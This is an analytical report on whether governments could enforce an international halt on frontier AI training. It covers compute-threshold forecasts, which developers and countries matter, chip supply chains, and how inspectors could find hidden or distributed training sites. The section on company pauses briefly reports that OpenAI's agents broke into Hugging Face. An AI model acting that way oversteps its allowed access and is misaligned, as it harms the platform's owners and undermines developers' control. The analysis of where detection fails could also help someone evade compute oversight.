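A running total would rise even if developers released the same number of models every year, but the annual number rises too. Going by the medians, about 22 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and about 48 in 2028. The last row stays at 14 to 16 from 2025 onwards. It is higher in 2024 because GPT-4o, the largest model of that year in the data, used only about a tenth of the year's training compute, which left enough for many other models of similar size.

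### Why a fixed threshold catches more models each year

Suppose the largest training run uses 16% of all training compute, and the models within a factor of ten of it together use 90%. If these models average 40% of the largest run's compute, there is room for 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.4), or about 14 of them. If total compute quadruples and these runs grow with it, there is still room for about 14, but more models exceed 10^25 FLOP because smaller ones that used to fall below that level have grown too.

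The historical counts show the same contrast. The number of notable models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP was 0 in 2020, 3 in 2021, 8 in 2022 and 19 in 2023. Over the same four years, the number released each year within a factor of ten of the largest training run was 7, 19, 16 and 11.

A halt resembles the fixed threshold. Its limit would either stay the same while chips get cheaper or be lowered as algorithms improve, and even more developers would be able to exceed a lower limit. A limit defined relative to the largest training run would have the same problem, because it would also become fixed once the halt stopped the largest run from growing.

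The forecast doesn't apply directly to a halt, though. Much of the growth it projects comes from companies spending more on training every year, and a halt would remove much of their reason to do so. The number of developers able to cross the threshold would probably still rise, but more slowly.

### How the forecast has held up

The intervals from Kumar and Manning's method contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, which they take as considerable evidence for the method. This is a weak test, since they fitted their model to data from those years. They also estimate 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, against Epoch's count of 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest run from the data.

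The figures for 2025 are a better check on the forecast. By the middle of the year, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out, which is consistent with the forecast of 45 by December. The forecast may have been too high for models above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's list has only two models with estimates above that level, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4, released in July, brings the count to three, which is the bottom of the forecast range for the end of the year. The true number could be higher, because Epoch has no compute figure for eight of the 33 models.

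For 2026, the median forecast is two models above 10^27 FLOP, but the largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, at half that. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that companies have been using their compute for experiments to find better training methods before they commit to longer runs. Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model but wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals. Compute may also be growing more slowly than the 4.1-fold a year that the forecast assumes. Epoch finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

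Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also makes a forecast, starting from investment in the largest training run. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with 2030 scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. The number of models close to the largest run in compute grows only 11% a year in the median scenario, reaching 11 in 2030. In both forecasts, far more models exceed a fixed threshold over time, while the number near the frontier stays small. However, both use the same database, so neither independently confirms the other.

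### From models to developers

Neither forecast is for the number of developers, and a few companies release a large share of the models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Seven of the 12 developers were American and three were Chinese. The others were Mistral, in France, and Saudi Aramco. At the same ratio, 165 models by the end of 2028 would come from 60 developers. That is probably too many, because the running total of models will include new ones from companies already counted.

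Training compute is also a poor guide to who is close to the frontier. Epoch's list includes Aramco but leaves out DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which built better models with less compute. The next table therefore compares developers by their models' ability. It lists each developer's first model that performed roughly as well as GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and shows whether the developer was still within about a year of the leaders in late 2026. The last column is a rough judgement, especially for ByteDance, MiniMax and Mistral.

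| Developer | Country | Entered with | Still near the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-4, 2023 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023 | yes |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | yes |
| Meta | United States | Llama 3.1-405B, 2024 | yes |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | United States | Grok-2, 2024 | yes |
| Inflection | United States | Inflection-2.5, 2024 | no, dropped out in 2024 |
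| Z.ai | China | GLM-4, 2024 | yes |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen2.5-72B, 2024 | yes |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | yes |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao-pro, 2024 | probably |
| 01.AI | China | Yi-Lightning, 2024 | no, dropped out in 2025 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K1.5, 2025 | yes |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-01, 2025 | probably |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large, 2024 | unclear |

Eleven of these companies were near the frontier at the end of 2024, and eleven or twelve are now. The big increase came earlier, when the number of rivals matching GPT-4 rose from none to about ten. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes frontier laboratories as forming at an accelerating rate and cites six formed between 2021 and 2023, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. But no company in the table was founded after 2023. Microsoft and Amazon may also belong in the table,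 since Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of their own frontier work.

Developers behind the leaders have moved closer to them. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that the number of developers within 100 points of the top model rose 2.4-fold, while the number within 200 points rose only 1.4-fold. Much of the growth within 100 points therefore probably came from developers that were already fairly close. This still makes a halt harder, because a developer that is close behind needs less time to reach whatever level the halt forbids.

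Looser definitions of the frontier produce very different counts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which 79 were Chinese and 68 American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for the same year, of which 50 were American and 30 Chinese. Both counts rely on Epoch's data.

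The supply-chain study also measures concentration by squaring each developer's percentage share of the models and adding up the squares. The result for 2025 is about 490, roughly what it would be if 20 developers had each released the same number of models. The same calculation by country gives about 5,500 for 2026, which is more concentrated than if two countries had split the models equally. A halt would therefore need the cooperation of very few governments to cover most of these models, even though many companies make them.

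### Training a base model or starting from someone else's

All the developers in the table trained their own base models, and a much larger group has trained weaker ones. According to *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025), no more than two organisations a year released their first foundation model before 2021, but 95 did so in 2023. A foundation model is a general model that others can adapt, and it can be quite small. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's cap.

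Still more companies modify models that others have trained. 01.AI joined them when it stopped training the largest models and began building products on DeepSeek's. Inflection dropped out of frontier development when Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff.

Counts of training runs leave out companies that modify existing models. Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, and it doesn't count modified versions of Llama separately. Kumar and Manning warn that regulators may have to deal with many more companies than their forecast suggests if the rules also cover those that modify models.

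There seems to be no reliable count of companies that build on others' models, but there are signs of how large the field is. In August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that offer general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These were only the companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about complying. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* finds that usage also became less concentrated among developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The number of equally used developers that would produce the observed concentration rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

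### What keeps newcomers out

Chips are the most obvious barrier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies that the whole country had roughly 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using. Yet at least four Chinese companies stayed within a year of the frontier, so a good developer can stay close behind the leaders even if a shortage of chips makes it hard to lead.

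Newcomers also have to compete with the leaders for chips. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic signed a series of large contracts. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Even a developer with plenty of chips may find it more profitable to rent them to a rival.

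Capital is a growing barrier because the leaders can increasingly pay for new models out of revenue. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. A newcomer without revenue needs patient investors or a rich parent company. Following the leaders costs much less, as MiniMax's budget shows, but still too much for most start-ups and universities.

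To reach the frontier, a company needs skilled researchers as well as money and chips. Meta had far more chips than most AI companies, but it still offered top researchers enormous pay packages to help it catch up. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, which has the most leading AI companies, has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. If more of them stay at home, other countries will find it easier to build a competitive team.

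The evidence on data is more mixed. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and the leading American companies no longer disclose how much data they use. A newcomer therefore has to rediscover much of how these developers prepare their data. But careful preparation can make up for a lot of model size. Stanford HAI credits data curation for the performance of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. These results are better evidence about narrow skills than about frontier capability.

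These barriers help much less if a halt sets a low limit. Overtaking OpenAI takes something like a million chips, but exceeding MIRI's cap takes only about 120. Few companies would lack the chips or money to do that, and the main obstacles would be skilled staff and good data, which inspectors can't count the way they count chips.

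## Which governments a halt has to bind

A halt might have to stop thousands of developers, because exceeding a low limit on training takes so few chips. Each developer works on some government's territory, so a halt would be an agreement between governments, in which each promises to stop everyone within its borders, including its own agencies. The number of governments that have to sign depends on where the chips are, who makes them and who could get more.

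### Why company pauses are not enough

The leading companies paused some of their work several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models and said it would resume once it was confident in its safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

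So a company can stop quickly when it is worried about its own models. But OpenAI chose what to stop and when to start again, and it couldn't stop anyone else. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it withdrew that pledge for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that stops alone mostly loses customers to a rival, so it can hardly promise to pause without such a lead.

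A government can refuse a licence for chips, cut off the electricity, send inspectors and prosecute people who lie to them. Finland used some of this power in 2026 for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A Finnish agency ordered work at two planned data centers to stop because Google's contractors had cleared more than 300 hectares of forest without the required environmental assessment, according to Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax” On Companies* (2026).

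Google could build somewhere else, and researchers can move too. Barnett warns that restrictions on research would fail if researchers settled in states that refuse to cooperate. A government can also run its own AI programme. Scher and Thiergart regard states as the main threat to an agreement, because states have the money and expertise to evade it. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they came to recognise the strategic importance of superintelligence.

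### Who could block what

Governments matter to a halt for different reasons. The last row of the table is a rough judgement about who has the money, skills and access to chips.

| Role | Governments | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Home of frontier developers | United States, China, possibly France | stop the leading training runs |
| Control of essential steps in making chips | Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, United States | cut off the supply of new chips |
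| Existing or planned host of large clusters | United States, China, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Finland, Malaysia, Japan, Australia and others | admit inspectors or refuse them |
| Potential home of a new frontier developer | Britain, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates and others | stay outside the agreement |

The supply chain gives a few governments a great deal of power. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and it can't do so without lithography machines from ASML, in the Netherlands. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough that they don't sit idle. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Japan supplies other important equipment and materials.

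Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories make them. He thinks a simpler manufacturing method is unlikely to appear soon, since new methods have historically taken decades to mature. The governments in the second row could therefore keep new chips from a holdout for years, but they couldn't take away the chips it already had.

Taiwan is the awkward case because China claims the island, so Beijing would have to accept a halt that depends on a government it doesn't recognise. Xi Jinping raised Taiwan when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A war over the island would probably stop most production of AI chips. It would also make negotiations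 hopeless, and Barnett expects that either side might then hurry to build more advanced AI for a military advantage.

### How compute is divided between countries

In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had very little.

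China's share may be smaller than that. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11%, based on Epoch's data on who owns chips, measured by the electricity the chips need. The forecast assumes that by 2031 China will have 15%, Europe 5%, and other countries 11%, which would leave 69% for the United States. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the share held by countries other than the United States and China would rise from about 10% to 16%.

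Stanford HAI estimates that the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents and that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The ten percent held by countries other than the United States and China is 1.7 million, enough for about 14 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^27 FLOP. If the total kept growing at that rate for two more years and the shares stayed the same, these countries would have 18.6 million, more than the whole world has now. This growth is a strong reason to start a halt early, even if the United States and China keep their share.

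These countries have so far used little of their compute to train frontier models. Poleg finds that American and Chinese models account for nearly all the frontier training compute in Epoch's database. Many of the chips in these countries belong to American companies, which must obey American law wherever the chips are. The US government could therefore shut down many clusters abroad.

### New clusters in the Gulf, Europe and India

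The Gulf states have the most ambitious plans outside the two leading countries. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) describes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, wants more than six gigawatts by 2034 and is planning an 84-megawatt project with Nvidia.

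Epoch puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts and 1.5 million H100-equivalents. With equally efficient chips, Humain's 84 megawatts would provide about 130,000 H100-equivalents. That cluster could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about three months at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, and Stargate UAE could do it in about a week. So a project that looks minor next to the American ones could break even the most permissive halt.

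The UAE doesn't necessarily have sole control over a cluster on its soil. The Abu Dhabi company G42 is building Stargate UAE, but the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, so either the Emirati or the US government could stop a training run there.

Europe has money and researchers but relies heavily on American companies for large clusters. In September, for example, Google committed €13 billion to AI infrastructure in Finland. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission subsidises access to tens of thousands of AI chips for local researchers and companies. These are too few chips to compete with OpenAI, but hundreds of times as many as a 10^24 FLOP training run needs.

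American policy could slow these programmes or make them more independent. On 20 November, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centers abroad and threatened them with a "tremendous tax". According to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026), he had not discussed this with his cabinet, and only Congress can impose taxes. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) values the Gulf projects exposed to this uncertainty at $153 billion.

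If American companies stayed at home, fewer chips would be abroad at first. But The National suggests that the threat could speed up home-grown AI development in the Gulf. On balance, that would make a halt harder to enforce, since Washington can give orders to OpenAI in Abu Dhabi but not to an Emirati company that uses its own chips.

### Export controls and China's own chips

Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls on chips can keep compute in few countries, which reduces the number of governments whose participation in a halt is crucial. They also consider a case in which export controls and excellent security keep the United States so far ahead that it can control the frontier through its own laws alone, at least for a while. That case no longer applies, because Chinese developers are now only months behind.

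Chips have also got past the controls, and even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled into China would be enough for two 10^27 runs at once. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database that tracks AI chips through customs and production records, but smuggled chips don't appear in customs records as AI chips. A halt would require Beijing to declare chips that American law forbids it to have. Washington would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for them, because otherwise their owners would have good reason to keep them hidden.

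Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in other countries. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips bound for any data center that supplies significant compute to companies based in China. Freedom Bunker reports that data centers already supplying these companies have 90 days to stop or get a licence, and that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need case-by-case approval. China's foreign and commerce ministries oppose the rule.

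Tighter controls give China more reason to make its own chips. It can buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but has ordered few, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says this is because China is building its own supply, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thinks China is probably many years behind, though as an American official defending the controls, he has an incentive to say so. Stanford HAI does find that Huawei's share of the world's AI compute is still small but growing.

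China's own chip production would hardly matter to a halt that China had joined, as long as inspectors could visit the factories. It would matter much more if China refused to join or left later, because the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could no longer cut off its chip supply. Barnett therefore wants to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Selling China finished chips gives it more compute now, but also makes it less urgent for China to build its own supply chain.

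### MIRI's two-power core

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs MIRI's agreement. Other states that are powerful or have particular influence over AI could join later, and the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are obvious candidates. The draft keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, for example to lower the training limit after an unexpected breakthrough. A separate technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections, but the United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

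The draft offers other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they join. Those that stay out would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then economic sanctions and visa bans, and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to attract nearly all other states. Barnett is more cautious, saying each could plausibly bring in its own allies.

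The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments, all American allies, might well follow Washington. China has fewer allies with a large role in AI, so it would contribute mainly by restraining itself. The United Arab Emirates has already moved towards the American side. It joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology initiative, in January and was one of nine American partners that pledged in November to safeguard sensitive AI technology. But such promises concern protecting technology from China and do not include an agreement to stop training models.

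### What could break the core

The plan gets harder if more countries acquire frontier developers or large clusters, because each of them gains bargaining power. It also gets harder if fewer countries follow Washington or Beijing. India, for instance, is not a formal ally of either. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force could contain a few states that refuse to comply, but not if those states already have a lot of hardware.

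Even an agreement between only the two powers could fail if either refused inspections. Both may keep AI chips at military sites, and neither wants the other's inspectors there. A government with no secret AI programme would have trouble proving that without opening its classified laboratories. Satellite images, records of chip sales and analysis of the power supply might replace some visits. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But he doesn't expect today's leaders to accept such inspections unless they come to see them as the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

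### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments were talking regularly about AI but had not agreed to any limit on its development. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), they held their first AI dialogue in September. When Xi visited Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

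In November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could help prepare for a halt, because governments that test models in similar ways would more easily agree on which ones are dangerous.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

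Trump's other remarks suggest he isn't considering a halt. He told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and said in Washington that whoever wins the AI race wins. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party takes control of Congress in January, but the president would still conduct the negotiations.

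The White House has also preferred voluntary promises at home. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force and sets no limit on training, so it binds the companies even less than their own pauses did.

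Relations between the two countries are at least good enough for them to negotiate. Their military officials met in Washington and Shanghai in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But progress on a memorandum about preventing military accidents had been slow, and an agreement to let each other's inspectors into data centers would be far harder to reach.

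### Whether two governments would be enough

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The first estimate fits the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for the leading open models, most of which are Chinese. The second is much harder to check, because no developer elsewhere is clearly close to the frontier.

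A third country might need longer than two years. Its developers would no longer have new American and Chinese models to learn from, and the two powers could cut off its chip supply. But a halt would leave many skilled researchers without work, and a holdout could hire them. Catching up would only bring the country to today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far that is from superintelligence.

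How much holdouts matter depends on where the limit is set. A 10^27 FLOP training run would occupy about 0.7% of the world's compute for 100 days, and few governments outside the two powers could gather that much without American companies. Almost any government could get the chips for a 10^24 FLOP run. But with today's methods, a model trained with that much compute would be weaker than models people can already download, so a holdout that slightly exceeded MIRI's limit would not immediately be dangerous.

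Two governments could therefore probably hold back frontier AI for the first few years, provided they kept their own promises and their companies stopped operating large clusters in countries that refused to join. Holdouts would matter more as training got cheaper and they bought more hardware. The two governments have the most influence over them now, while the Gulf states, India and Europe still depend on foreign chips. A country that had already stockpiled a million chips would gain much less from an offer of more in return for inspections.

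## What inspectors could still find as training runs get smaller

Governments that agree to a halt have to know where the chips are, on their own territory and on each other's. Large data centers are easy to find. A lower training limit makes small sites matter too, and there are many more of them.

### Three tasks, one of which gets much harder

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that governments must supervise any collection of chips large enough to be used to break the agreement. Governments therefore have to keep supervised chips within the rules, bring newly made chips under supervision, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

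Supervising known chips is the inspectors' most straightforward task. Governments can gather the chips in monitored buildings with inspectors, cameras, and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. If they still can't tell what a chip is doing, they can have it switched off, and as a last resort they can shut down the whole building. This works however low the limit on training runs is, because inspectors watch every chip, but it costs more when there are more owners. Older chips without built-in security are harder to supervise, and nobody knows whether instruments outside the chip can make up for that in every case.

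New chips are also manageable, because so few factories make them that governments could track each chip to a supervised building or stop production. If a dangerous run ever needed only simple chips, somebody might build a secret factory to make them. But that factory would still be bigger than the data centers inspectors would have to find by then.

The search for undeclared chips is the task that fails as the limit falls. If governments control new production, they have to search only once, at the start of the agreement, since no new chips can reach a hidden site. But any site they miss can break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten find that two of the four proposals with numerical limits (Aguirre's and that of Al Ramiah and colleagues) include no measures for finding hidden sites.

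### Counting chips

Investigators can compare the number of chips sold with the number whose owners they know. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which attributes 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to named companies. These figures seem to count H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

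Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies that the dataset doesn't list individually, and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

I would be wary of that bound if it were the only evidence a government had.

 

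The dataset's figures are estimates that Epoch AI derives from sales, company disclosures, analysts' reports and the press. Its estimate for Google's own chips is almost 4 million, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range spans 1.4 million chips, more than the million supposedly missing. The Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips, perhaps another 660,000 H100-equivalents. Governments could get better estimates by demanding sales and delivery records.

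Even with a correct list of owners, inspectors wouldn't know which buildings to visit. Epoch had located facilities containing only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for the largest ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. A 100-megawatt site holds roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, so even these smaller sites could be big enough to break any of the proposed limits.

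### Looking for buildings

Epoch AI looks for large data centers in news, permits and satellite images, and identifies them by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. The cooling equipment also helps it estimate how much computing goes on inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and chip data to estimate that one site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers.

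Smaller sites lose these features one by one. The last two columns of the table show how long each site would take to reach the lowest and highest proposed ban thresholds, at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | very large cooling plant | 3 hours | 4 months |
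| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 1 day | over 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | 12 days | over 30 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 4 months | over 300 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off as much heat as a far larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of chillers that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

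Electricity records are similarly ambiguous. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, while most buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 mining sites in the United States. A steady load of 10 megawatts therefore narrows the search but doesn't prove that the site is a data center. Large hospitals and cold stores can draw a steady megawatt, and a 100-kilowatt load is too small to stand out among millions of commercial customers. Ansari adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate.

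False alarms matter more as the number of candidate sites grows. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites, inspectors would make about ten wasted visits with 1,000 candidates and 10,000 with a million.

Combining methods helps, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power. But some methods need the host government's cooperation. Satellites can photograph any site, while aircraft need permission to enter the airspace and inspectors need the utility company to share its records. Seismic and acoustic sensors can help with underground sites, but only once inspectors know roughly where to put them.

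Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody has deliberately hidden them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They can't rule out undiscovered, deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### How firm the 10,000-chip figure is

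The figure is based on a single open-source project, Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a very small number. The sample also had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test doesn't show where in that range detection begins to fail.

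Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and also that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reveal. A determined agency with informants and intercepted messages could presumably find some smaller sites. The estimate for hidden sites is even more uncertain.

Inspectors might also do worse. The study considers only what is technically possible, so it leaves out legal obstacles and states that refuse access. It doesn't work out how the United States and China would check each other's searches, or what they would do after finding a violation.

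If the figure is roughly right, searching for buildings would work much better for enforcing a high compute limit than a low one. A site just too small to find would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only about a day to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. To enforce that cap this way, inspectors would have to find sites with 100 chips, which have no distinctive appearance.

### Training across many sites

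All of this assumes that a training run happens in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan describe both distributed training by a single developer and decentralised training, in which volunteers or paid contributors each supply some of the hardware.

Slow connections used to make it impractical to split a training run across distant sites. Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates after every step, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years. Newer methods send much less data because each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, and the changes are compressed.

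*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run with a well-documented amount of compute. Each contributor trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates with the others, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a much smaller model.

For training compute, the next table again assumes six operations per parameter per token.

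| Run | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Contributors | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to about 14 sites at once | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | approved participants only | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 at once, at least 70 in total | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
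| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines over 40 days | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

Two companies claim to have trained larger models. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained one with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile, and has promised to repeat the training in public. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* announces distributed training at the scale of 100 billion parameters. Both companies are promoting their own work, and parameter count alone doesn't show how much compute a run used.

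Training Covenant-72B took about half the compute allowed under MIRI's cap and roughly a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark thinks people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 (*ImportAI 449*). Psyche Consilience scored 24.2% on the same test, no better than guessing.

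The size gap between decentralised and frontier training runs may shrink. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports Epoch's estimate that decentralised runs are growing twentyfold a year and frontier runs fivefold. If both rates continued, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. But decentralised runs started from almost nothing, and the twentyfold rate will be harder to keep up as the runs need more hardware.

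Inspectors could easily find these projects because they recruit contributors openly. Covenant-72B used a public blockchain to coordinate them. Each contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so MIRI's draft would have required every contributor to register. Pluralis-8B would be harder for a halt to cover. *Agora* (2026), the paper on that run, reports that most of its machines used consumer graphics chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. At the same pace, though, the network would need more than four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

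### The gap in MIRI's draft

A secret training run by one organisation is the greater worry. MIRI's draft banned unregistered clusters that work together over a network, but according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), inspectors might not be able to enforce the ban. Each site could be too small to need registration, and an inspector who found one might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger operation.

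The draft had relied on slow connections to prevent this. It counted chips as one cluster if they were linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any home connection but slower than the links inside a data center. The newer training methods need far less bandwidth than that.

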